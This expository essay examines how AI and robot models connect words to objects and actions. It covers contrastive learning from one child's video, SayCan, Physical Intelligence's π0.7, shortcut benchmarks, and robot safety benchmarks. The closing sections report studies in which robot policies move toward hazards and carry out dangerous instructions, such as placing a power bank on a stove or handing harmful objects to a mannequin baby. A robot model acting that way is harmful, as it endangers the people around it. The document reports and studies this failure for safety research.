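Children learn words without 400 million captions. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (*Science*, 2024), Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake tested how far the same contrastive method gets with one child's experience. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking time, from a camera he wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired frames with transcripts of what people said to him at the time, which gave about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, and trained a model on the pairs.

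These pairs are much messier than captioned images. A parent may talk about a ball that has rolled under the sofa, or say "look at that" about something outside the frame. The model has to learn from many examples, because "ball" is paired with frames containing a ball only somewhat more often than other words are.

To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and counted the frame whose vector was closest to the word's as its choice. Over 22 words, it was right 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, which was trained on vastly more data, scored 66.7% on the same test. When the researchers trained the model on shuffled data, in which utterances were no longer paired with frames from the same moment, its score dropped almost to chance. This shows that the model learned word meanings from utterances and frames that occurred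 together.

The model did less well on objects outside the child's home. When tested on 64 words with photographs of single objects on a plain white background, it was right about 35% of the time, which is above chance but far below how well a two-year-old uses the words he knows.

In the last section's terms, the experiment gives a model a few directly grounded words, which Harnad says a text-only model lacks. It doesn't assume that the model starts out knowing what a ball is, although the researchers did help by training its vision network beforehand on the same child's video without any words. People had also already divided the speech into written words. A bigger difference from the child is that he could reach for the ball, while the model received only still frames from his video and had no way to find out that balls roll or mugs spill.

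### Suggestions weighted by what the robot can do

A robot also needs to get from words to movements. One simple way is to let a language model pick from a list of movements the robot has already learned. Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots built the best-known system of this kind, SayCan, and described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022).

Their starting point was that language models give advice with no idea of where the robot is or what it can do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, one might suggest a vacuum cleaner. SayCan therefore gives each skill on the robot's list two scores. The language model supplies the first, which is the probability that a description of the skill, such as "find a sponge", would come next in a sensible answer to the request. A second network supplies the other by estimating from the current camera image how likely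 the robot is to succeed if it tries the skill now. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

$$\text{score}(k) = p(k \text{ is a useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(k \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

Suppose someone asks for the mug to go in the sink while the robot is standing in the hall with an empty gripper. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the language model gives "put the mug in the sink" 0.6 and "find the mug" 0.3. The robot isn't holding the mug, so the first skill's estimated chance of success is only 0.1. The second skill's is 0.9, because the robot can nearly always go and look for something. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot goes to find the mug. Once it has picked the mug up, the success estimates change and "put the mug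 in the sink" has the highest product.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Without the success estimates, it chose a suitable sequence 67% of the time, even though the language model had no information about the robot's surroundings.

SayCan links words to the world only through its named skills. Engineers wrote each name and trained a movement to go with it, so the arm won't pick up a mug unless someone has trained a skill for that, however much text about mugs the language model was trained on. Nothing the arm does changes the language model, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, attaching the robot does nothing to ground the model's states.

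### From instruction to movement in one network

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without choosing from a list of named skills. Its developers start with a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In most of these recordings, a person performs a task by operating the robot remotely. The developers hope the resulting model will combine, for example, what the original model learned about mugs from the internet with how to grip one.

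*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed recent accounts of such a model. The US start-up Physical Intelligence presented the model, also called π0.7, in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters, or weights. Around 4 billion are in a vision-language model that started out as Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and 860 million are in a separate network called the action expert. Gemma's image network was trained with a variant of the contrastive method that CLIP made familiar, so the first step from the word "mug" to the gripper's movement relies on the same kind of link between words and images.

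π0.7 receives current images from up to four cameras (one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear), along with up to six earlier frames from each, taken a second apart. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt containing the instruction. It outputs an action chunk, a short run of future commands. Each chunk covers 50 steps, or one second for most robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images. If someone slides the mug across the table while the arm is reaching for it, the arm should be able to change course in roughly half a second.

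The training objective is to imitate:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize the probability that the policy π assigns to the actions *a* that the recorded robot took over the next *H* steps, given the recent observations *o* and the prompt *C*. This has the same form as next-token prediction, with movements in place of words, and it raises the same question about what training selects for. The policy scores well for doing what the demonstrator did, even where the demonstrator fumbled, because the formula doesn't measure whether the mug reached the sink.

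Imitating movements ties a model to objects much more tightly than imitating text does. A demonstrator's hand moves to where the mug is, so the policy has to work out the position of that particular mug from the camera image to predict the hand's movement. An error of a few centimetres makes the prediction worse. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training would therefore tend to favour internal states that carry information about mugs.

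It makes training less likely to connect those states to the *word*. If every recording made at a certain sink shows someone washing a mug, the image of the sink is enough to predict the movement, and a policy can ignore the instruction without becoming less accurate. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on such data often ignore the language and repeat what was in the recordings. The formula makes the policy follow the instruction only if people did different things in similar scenes and the prompts specify what they did.

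### Why movement has its own network

Early VLAs had no action expert. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, produced motor commands as tokens, just as it did words. This was elegant but slow, and its largest version produced only one to three commands a second. A robot with two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, needs 14 numbers per command, or 700 numbers a second at 50 commands a second. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on this family of models, points out that the arm has to keep moving while objects slip and new images arrive, and cannot wait for a model to produce its commands one at a time.

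The action expert uses flow matching to produce all 50 steps of a chunk together. This method also deals with the problem of demonstrators doing the same task in different ways. Suppose a kettle stands between the gripper and the mug, and half the demonstrators went round it to the left and half to the right. A network that outputs the single movement closest on average to all the demonstrations would steer the gripper down the middle and into the kettle.

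In flow matching, training takes a demonstrated chunk *a* and a chunk of random numbers ε, and mixes them in a proportion *s* between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. In its standard form, training reduces

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_s, s, o, C) - (a - \varepsilon) \big\|^2, \qquad x_s = (1-s)\,\varepsilon + s\,a$$

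where *v* is the network's prediction. To produce a movement, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions for a few small steps (five in π0.7) until a smooth movement is left. Some starting noise leads round the left of the kettle and some round the right, but little of it should lead into the kettle. Strictly speaking, as Ai and colleagues note, this method raises an approximate lower bound on the log-likelihood in the imitation objective, because the exact value is hard to compute.

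Keeping the action expert separate also protects what the larger network has already learned. The action expert reads the larger network's internal activity, but the training procedure stops the action expert's errors from changing the larger network's weights. The larger network instead learns about movement by predicting the same actions as discrete tokens, which Ai and colleagues describe as a comparatively stable way to train. So, unlike SayCan's language model, the part of π0.7 that recognises a mug has also been trained to predict how robot arms move when handling one.

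### What goes into the prompt

Models before π0.7 in the same series received only a short description of the task, such as "open the fridge door", which does not specify where to grip the handle. Ai and colleagues attribute most of π0.7's improvement to a much fuller prompt. Besides the overall task, it can contain the current step ("pick up the peeler"), pictures of what the robot should bring about next, and labels for how well the robot did the task in the recording. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so people can use the finished model with whatever parts they have.

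The pictures are called subgoal images. During training, many of them are frames from a few seconds later in the same recording. When the robot is working, those later frames don't exist yet, so a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, generates the images. This model started as a program for generating and editing images. Given the current camera views and the words "open the fridge door", it produces views of the same fridge with its door open. The policy then works out which movement leads from the present view to the generated one, which is easier than working it out from words. Ai and colleagues call the world model lightweight, although with 14 billion parameters it is almost three times the size of the policy. It needs four high-end processors and 1.25 seconds to generate each set of images, and the robot keeps moving while it waits. Some other robot models base the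 whole policy on video prediction.

Imitation copies mistakes, and the labels address this weakness. Human annotators scored each recording for quality from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp something. The prompt includes these labels and the length of the recording. π0.7 can therefore learn from failed attempts, because the labels identify them as failures. When people use the model, they always set the quality to 5 and the mistake label to false, and ask for a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

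Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without the labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while more data could make the models trained without labels worse. The labels also change what π0.7 learns to represent. The training objective alone doesn't distinguish between a mug in the gripper and one that has just slipped out. An annotator does, so the model now has to account for a person's judgement of success, made from a recording.

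### Instructions in unfamiliar rooms

Physical Intelligence designed, ran and scored all the tests of π0.7, so they are weaker evidence of instruction following than independent tests would be. Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or tasks new to a particular robot.

One set of tests took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row to tidy things away, use the furniture and wipe up spills. π0.7 followed a high share of these, clearly more than the company's two earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6. In another test, the researchers referred to objects in unusual ways, such as "the object I would use to eat soup" or "the fruit on the largest plate". All three models managed plain instructions like "pick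 up the spoon", but π0.7 was much better at the unusual ones, and better still with subgoal images.

The most informative tests of grounding told the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In that data, a robot clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for seven plates, cups and other dishes to go in the bin and five pieces of rubbish to go in the tub. A policy that recognised every object but ignored the words would sort all twelve the wrong way. The earlier models struggled with this, and π0.7 did much better. That is good evidence that the words affect where its arm goes, which is part of what grounding requires.

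A second test also reversed a task in the training data, which included recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. The company had collected no recordings of food being moved back. When asked to move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7 succeeded only with subgoal images. The world model, which had learned from a very large number of web images and videos, turned the unfamiliar instruction into a picture, and the policy followed that picture. The complete system could therefore follow the instruction even though the policy alone had not learned to connect those words with that movement.

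### The sweet potato and the air fryer

Ai and colleagues also tried π0.7 on kitchen appliance tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations. For short tasks, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or scooping rice into a cooker, a single instruction was often enough. Longer tasks were harder. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, the robot made a reasonable attempt when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but had a few false starts and did not finish.

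The robot did much better when a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers call this coaching, and also used it to get the robot to unload an air fryer and toast a bagel. They then used the coaching sessions to train a higher-level policy that chooses the next instruction based on the scene. With this policy in the coach's place, the robot did about as well as it had with a person, and nobody had to operate its arms to teach it the new task.

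π0.7 could already open things and pick things up, and it learned to load an air fryer from a sequence of these familiar steps. This resembles Harnad's zebra example, because in both a new word gets its meaning from a few directly grounded ones. For the robot, those words are mostly verbs and the result is a movement.

It is disputed how new the air fryer task was to π0.7. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It considers these quite different from what π0.7 did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data it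 is hard to tell which tasks are really unseen, but they argue that generalisation consists of combining old skills in new ways anyway.

They have some evidence for this. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks made π0.7 much worse at new short tasks, while removing a random fifth did less harm. That suggests the model draws on many different recordings, though it doesn't rule out that a few close matches explain the air fryer result. The dispute matters less for grounding than it first seems, because a person who has watched someone else load an air fryer doesn't mean anything less by the words.

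More troubling, a robot's success can depend heavily on how a task is worded. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can...*, a researcher named Shi recalled an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. She said the rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. These figures come from an interview rather than the paper's results, and Shi blamed the team's poor prompts for the early failures. But a person who understood the first explanation would not have needed half an hour of rewording. The robot could evidently make the movements, and connected them to only some descriptions of the task. It was the people who adapted, by finding out which words worked, whereas communicative grounding between two people usually requires some effort from both.

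### A shirt and a heavier robot

A model that had only memorised which joint movements go with "fold the shirt" could not use those words to control a robot with different joints. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry-folding data on a small robot with two light arms, and none on its UR5e, which has two long, heavy industrial arms. It then asked its model π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with the UR5e.

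With subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts. For comparison, the researchers asked ten of their most experienced human operators to fold a shirt by controlling the UR5e remotely, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators had all used the small robot a great deal, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e, and they had no practice beforehand. On a finer measure, which gives credit for each completed fold, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%. The operators made only 30 attempts in total, so their success rate could easily be ten points too high or too low. They were also controlling an awkward machine from a distance, and could presumably fold a shirt easily by hand.

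π0.7 folded cloth differently on the UR5e than operators do on the small robot. The operators often tilt the gripper and press the fabric against the table before lifting it, while π0.7 brought the UR5e's gripper down vertically, which suits the way those arms are mounted. The method also changed for putting shirts in a bag. The small robot had held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other, while a taller, one-armed UR5e reached over and dropped the shirt in. So π0.7 had learned something about folding and bagging that goes beyond one robot's movements. It did have some experience with the two-armed UR5e, because its training data included that robot doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack.

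These results are stronger evidence of sensorimotor grounding than any from text-only models. Training on robots adds most to what models learn about how words relate to bodily movement, the area where Xu and colleagues found language models weakest. The results are weaker evidence that π0.7 and a person mean the same thing by "fold". The researchers counted a fold as complete if the edges lined up to within five inches, and nobody tested how π0.7 would respond to an instruction to fold a letter or a deckchair.

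### Newer models

π0.7 was still the newest model that Physical Intelligence had described by name when it opened its models to other companies in October 2026. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's "latest models" without saying which they are. Customers upload their own demonstrations, train a model on them, test it on their robots and use its failures to decide what to record next. One of them, Almond, reached a model that removes rough edges from metal parts after four days of this. In this process the physical result does affect what the model learns, but only because an engineer sees the part land in the wrong place and records more demonstrations.

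A few days later, Nature Will (2026), a company in San Francisco, announced Natura-1, a 50-billion-parameter model that controls robot hands with fingers rather than simple grippers. The company trained it on language, images, video and action together, including more than a million hours of first-person video, the same kind of material as the child's 61 hours. Nature Will says that the model follows instructions for tasks it was not trained on, including instructions about what *not* to do, but its announcement includes no success rates.

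## Tests of whether robots act on what words mean

A robot can succeed at "pick up the mug" without linking the word "mug" to mugs. Suppose that in every demonstration the mug stands at the left end of the table and the bowl at the right. A policy trained on these demonstrations can do well by moving the arm left whenever the instruction contains "mug" and gripping whatever is there. This would go unnoticed until someone swapped the mug and the bowl.

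Researchers call rules of this kind shortcuts. Success rates often fail to reveal them, because in most tests the objects are roughly where they were during training. To detect a shortcut, researchers have to break the pattern it depends on while keeping the rest of the task the same.

### Five objects on a simulated table

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, used a very simple task to test whether a robot acts on what words mean. They put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker pen on a simulated table in front of a robot arm and gave it instructions such as "grasp the mug". The arm makes the same kind of movement for every object, so the instruction only matters for choosing the target.

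The demonstrations came from other programs, which the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. These programs received the exact position of every object, so they didn't need to locate objects in camera images. This made it easy to record up to 100,000 successful grasps, whereas robot benchmarks typically supply a few hundred demonstrations per task.

The researchers placed the objects with four levels of randomness. With small jitter, each object stayed within its own area of 4 by 6 cm, and the one in the centre didn't move. This is about the same variation as in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Medium jitter enlarged the areas to 8 by 12 cm, and large jitter to 12 by 16 cm. With full randomness, any object could stand anywhere in a space of 35 by 50 cm.

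The researchers scored each attempt on three measures. *Success* means the gripper was holding the right object at the end. *Grasp-anything* means it held any object at some point. *Reach* means it finished within 5 cm of the right object, whether or not it was holding it. They tested SmolVLA, a small open model with 450 million parameters, at every level. They tested π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7 with 3.6 billion parameters, only at the two hardest levels because of the computation required. Each figure below is a percentage of 100 attempts.

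| Placement | Model | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jitter | SmolVLA | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Medium jitter | SmolVLA | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Large jitter | SmolVLA | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Full randomness | SmolVLA | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Large jitter | π0.5 | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| Full randomness | π0.5 | 6 | 15 | 16 |

As jitter increased from small to medium, SmolVLA succeeded less often because it failed more grasps, though it still reached the right object almost every time. Dividing its success rate by the rate at which it reached the right object suggests that it managed the grasp about 90% of the time at small jitter and 40% at medium. At full randomness, its success fell further because it hardly ever got near the right object.

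The high reach scores show that SmolVLA was using its cameras, but not that it connected the word "mug" to the mug itself. At large jitter, SmolVLA finished within 5 cm of the mug every time, while an arm that always went to the middle of the mug's area would do so only about 40% of the time. However, each object still had an area largely to itself, so SmolVLA could have treated "mug" as "whatever is in the left-hand area".

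More data did not help SmolVLA at full randomness. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations changed its success from 2% to 1% and left reach at 4%. π0.5 improved slightly, from 4% to 6% on success and from 11% to 16% on reach. This comparison may understate the benefit of more data. By default, the researchers trained for 30,000 steps of 128 examples, or 3.84 million in total. The 100,000 demonstrations contain about 5 million moments, so at that setting training would have ended before the model had seen all of them once.

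Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures at full randomness to choosing the target, because SmolVLA did better with only one object on the table. But even then, success was only 15%, with reach at 38% and grasp-anything at 24%. Adding a second object cut both reach and grasp-anything to 4%. If the second object had only made the policy choose at random between the two, reach would have halved to about 19% and grasp-anything would have stayed near 24%. The second object seems to have disrupted the policy's ability to find any object, and the researchers did observe the arm making smooth grasps at seemingly arbitrary spots. If so, these failures reveal little about what the policy connects with the word "mug".

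### A familiar mug in an unfamiliar place

Emukpere and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence because it kept the objects easy to find. They went back to small jitter and placed each object in three of the five areas during training, keeping the other two for the test. SmolVLA's training data therefore included many examples of the mug, and showed the arm grasping objects in every area, but never showed the mug in its two test areas.

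Its success rate fell from 44% on familiar pairings of object and area to 0% on the new ones. Its reach rate fell from 100% to 2%, while its grasp-anything rate fell only from 57% to 31%. On the new pairings, the gripper picked something up in nearly a third of the attempts but never finished with the right object.

In the familiar pairings, the mug could be in any of three areas and the arm went to the correct one every time, so SmolVLA must have used something in the image to choose the area and hadn't just learned one place for each word. In the test attempts, it reached the mug only 2% of the time, far below the roughly 20% expected from picking one of the five areas at random. This suggests that when given the word "mug", the policy kept moving the arm to places where the mug had stood in training. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, one would expect this from a state that training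 kept because it carried information about *mugs in these three places*, and nothing in the demonstrations favoured a state that carried information about mugs in general.

Emukpere and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, with one skill and two models, and did not reword the instructions. They tested only SmolVLA on new pairings. For π0.5, they trained only the action expert, the part that produces movements, and left the larger vision-language network unchanged. Training the whole model might have given a better result.

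### When the instruction is blank

In that experiment the word at least affected where the arm went. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that other robot models can succeed without using the instruction at all. They tested ten models on altered versions of LIBERO's tasks, varying seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction.

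Many of the changes sharply lowered success rates. π0, an earlier model in the same series as π0.5, succeeded 94.2% of the time on the original tasks, but only 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Rewording the instruction had less effect than most changes, lowering success by an average of about 25 percentage points across the ten models. OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 81.5% with rewording.

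To test whether this meant that the models coped well with unfamiliar wording, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on the group of LIBERO tasks that vary the object, and dropped substantially only on long tasks with several steps. The researchers then kept the scene and changed the target, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. Success also collapsed when they replaced all the camera images with black frames. The models were relying on what the scene looked like, which was usually enough to identify the task.

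LIBERO-Plus also shows how easy it is to mistake a memorised position for recognition of an object. Five of the models succeeded almost as often when the researchers added distracting objects to the table. These models could have been recognising the target, or they could have been reaching for a memorised position, which clutter elsewhere wouldn't affect. When the researchers moved the target, the models' success dropped significantly.

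### Sending the arm to the right object

If a policy mostly goes wrong in choosing where to act, it might still be able to do the rest of the task once something else brings the gripper to the right object. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, built a repair on this idea, called referential guidance or ReGuide. They split the probability of completing a stage of a task, such as grasping, into two factors:

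$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{reaches the right object}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{reaches the right object})$$

ReGuide is meant to raise the first factor without retraining the policy. A separate program locates the object named in the instruction, and ReGuide predicts where the gripper is going by adding up the policy's next movements. If the gripper is heading for the wrong object, ReGuide steers it to a position and angle from which the demonstrations show a successful grasp, then returns control to the policy. If the task is to put a mug in the sink, ReGuide can take over again to correct the destination.

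Zhang and colleagues tested ReGuide on 16 tasks, each made by changing one element of a LIBERO task: the destination, the target object, the surrounding scene, or the object itself, which they replaced with one the policy had never handled. Each model attempted each task 50 times. Without ReGuide, π0.5 succeeded in 94.0% of attempts at the original tasks and 39.0% of attempts at the altered ones. With ReGuide, it succeeded in 94.5% of attempts at the altered tasks when the simulator supplied the objects' exact positions, and in 87.5% when a vision system had to find them.

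The researchers also trained π0.5 on 250 demonstrations with a real arm. It succeeded in 86% of attempts at the tasks it had learned, but in only 15 out of 100 attempts with new combinations or unfamiliar objects. ReGuide raised this to 90 out of 100, using a depth camera and a program that finds objects from a written description. Both versions faced the same layouts, and π0.5 alone never succeeded where ReGuide failed.

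To test how much ReGuide depended on the policy's own skill, the researchers replaced the policy's movements, from the first time it got control back, with a simple routine that lowers the gripper and closes it. Success on the altered tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. The policy's skill therefore mattered a good deal, and the policy had mostly lacked the connection between the instruction and the right object. This was less true of OpenVLA-OFT and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which reached 70.8% and 69.1% with ReGuide. Many of their remaining failures came after the gripper had arrived in the right place. Each completed a task with a moka pot only 2 times in 50, compared with 49 for π0.5.

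ReGuide connects the word "mug" to the right object in a separate program, so the robot can act on the right mug even though its policy still has the old shortcut. That might satisfy an engineer, but the repair is only as good as the program that finds the objects, and it needs demonstrations of a suitable grasp to copy. It would also have to be extended to handle instructions that can't be reduced to moving one object to one place.

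### Do larger models and more varied data solve the problem?

There are some signs that they help. On the altered LIBERO tasks of Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 scored 39.0% and the older π0 scored 8.5%. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, π0.7 often sorted dishes and rubbish in ways that went against the patterns in its training data. None of the four studies in this part of the section tested π0.7, so it's unclear how it would do on their tasks.

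*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on DROID's recordings of one type of robot arm working in many real places. The models attempted 120 new pick-and-place tasks in a realistic simulation, ten times each. This avoids a weakness of LIBERO, where models are usually trained and tested in nearly the same scenes.

π0.5 came first with a success rate of 28.0%. A faster-training variant of π0 called π0-FAST scored 15.5%, GR00T N1.6 scored 7.2%, and π0 itself scored 5.0%. For the four models that also had scores on RoboArena, a test with real robots, the two tests put them in the same order. Four models are too few to prove much, but the agreement makes it less likely that the low scores were just a product of the simulation.

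The varied data seemed to weaken the link between an object and a place. In two simple tasks that involved putting a banana in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time when the researchers moved the objects by up to 20 cm, and 62.5% of the time when they moved them by up to 30 cm. Both rates are far higher than its 6% at full randomness on Emukpere's table, although the tasks and training were different.

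The models had more trouble with words. When Yang and colleagues replaced the standard instructions with vaguer ones for the same tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. Its success rate was 23.8% on tasks that depended on recognising a colour and 21.0% on those that depended on spatial relations. Not all of these failures came from misunderstanding the instructions, since a robot can also find the right object and drop it. An attempt could also count as successful despite a mistake, as in one where the robot also picked up an orange that nobody had asked for and put it in the bin.

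The kind of variety in the demonstrations probably matters more than their number, because a robot trained by imitation needs the words only where similar scenes call for different movements. A result for APT, one of the methods for improving instruction following that Zhang and colleagues compared with their own, supports this. Of APT's 195 successes on the altered tasks, 187 came in a scene that training had paired with ten different instructions, where it had needed the words to choose the right movement.

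Emukpere's fully random table is a counterexample of sorts, because any of its five objects could be the target and only the instruction identified it. SmolVLA still failed there, but it could barely find an object standing alone, so the failure may have had more to do with learning to see and grasp than with understanding the words.

A robot model with broad training can still pick up new shortcuts when it is fine-tuned. The copy of π0.5 that completed only 15 of 100 unfamiliar tasks on a real arm had the same broad training as any other copy before researchers fine-tuned it on 250 demonstrations of five tasks. Businesses that adapt a general model to their own kitchen or warehouse will often train it in a similar way. Larger models and more varied data appear to reduce the problem, but a company would still need to move the mug to test whether its robot follows the word "mug" or has just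 learned to reach left.

### Recognising danger in words and pictures

A robot that always finds the right mug might still hand a toddler one full of boiling water. Safety tests also raise the question of whether a robot acts on what it has learned, since a model may be able to describe a danger without changing its movements to avoid it.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark was an early large test of how well general-purpose AI models understand physical safety in situations a robot might face. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They also tried to improve the models' answers with "constitutions", which are lists of rules in ordinary language, and with automatic methods for amending those rules.

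For its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*) used AI models to turn accident reports from American hospital emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. One report described a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. People supplied the correct answers. The model being tested has to identify the most likely injury, its severity, and whether a proposed action would make things better or worse. For the videos, it also has to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. In a third part, with 164 images, the model is given a limit of the robot's body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and has to point to objects the robot can safely handle.

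On the written scenarios, the best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect the risk, where the best score was 74%. Scores for recognising risks were lower on video than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell less, and it placed the last chance to intervene within half a second of people's answer in 56% of the videos.

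The models did worst on rules about the limits of the robot's body. They pointed to an object that broke the stated rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the leading models had the most trouble with rules about the gripper's shape and type. This fits what Xu and colleagues found about text and the body, since people seldom write down which objects will twist out of a simple clamp. The gap may not be hard to close. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 more examples with written reasoning, it broke fewer rules than any general model they had tested.

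These were the leading models of September 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. A bigger limitation is that the models only answered questions about danger, and no robot moved. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that a policy built on such a model will stop a robot's arm.

### What happens inside a robot model when something goes wrong

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for an internal reaction to danger in three robot models, GR00T N1.7, X-VLA and VLA-JEPA. They showed the models frames from 1,506 videos of a robot causing harm at home, for example by dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. The instruction was always "complete the household task".

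To measure the reaction, they took the change δ in a model's internal activity from one frame to the next and compared it with the changes in calm frames, before any harm was visible. Leaving out a small correction, their score is

$$Q = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(\delta_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}$$

where *j* runs over the numbers that make up the activity, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each number's change in calm frames. A high *Q* means that the activity has changed in an unusual way.

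In the parts of the models that process images and language, *Q* peaked at about the moment the harm became visible. The parts that produce movements reacted less. But a falling mug is also a sudden movement on the screen, so a model could react to the movement without detecting the harm. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar amounts of visual change, the difference in *Q* shrank to about a third of its size. GR00T N1.7's language network was an exception, as its activity stayed unusual even after they controlled for timing, visual change and the type of danger.

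They then checked which way the arm would move. They rebuilt the distances between gripper and danger in a simple simulation, ran the model's first action and calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{distance to the danger before} - \text{distance after}}{\text{distance the gripper moved}}$$

If the gripper starts 30 cm from a burning pan, moves 5 cm and ends up 26 cm away, *R* is 4/5, or 0.8. A value of 1 means the gripper moved straight towards the pan, and −1 means it moved straight away. In the larger of the two sets of videos, all three models mostly moved the gripper towards the danger. In the smaller set, two of them did the same, but X-VLA moved it towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

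This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the models recognised a danger and approached it anyway. Vo and Phung point out that they had no comparison with calm frames, so the arms might have moved in the same direction without any danger. Harm in these videos also tends to happen where the robot has to work. Moving towards a burning pan isn't always a mistake, because a robot has to get close to turn off the hob.

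### The same movement, made safe or dangerous

Tests of complete tasks are more informative, but they can make a clumsy robot look cautious. For example, a robot told to put a phone on a hot stove might seem to avoid the danger when it has only dropped the phone on the way. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to several earlier safety benchmarks. One is SafeAgentBench, which evaluates whether an AI agent plans safely when given hazardous tasks, but rarely pairs them with harmless tasks that need the same movements. Without such pairs, a less capable robot can score better on safety than a more capable one.

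HazardArena pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that has the same layout and nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or an electrical socket. The benchmark has 51 dangerous tasks, and the main experiments used ten pairs. The researchers trained four robot models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only, then gave them instructions for both the safe and the dangerous tasks.

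As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 succeeded at 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of their dangerous twins in simulation. Chen and colleagues also recorded when a robot reached a *commit* point, at which the harmful result was imminent. π0 reached this point in 61% of its dangerous attempts.

They repeated the test with π0 on a real arm, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. Across five families of tasks, with 100 attempts per instruction, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In the tasks that involved handing the mannequin an object, it succeeded 89% of the time when the object was safe and 82% when it was dangerous.

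The success rates don't show whether the robot understood the dangerous instruction and carried it out anyway, or hardly used the instruction at all. The earlier experiments suggest the second explanation is possible. Because the twins share a layout, a policy that ignored the changed word and repeated a familiar movement might also put the power bank on the stove. In either case, the danger did little to stop the robot. Training hadn't taught it to stop, since every demonstration showed a robot finishing its task.

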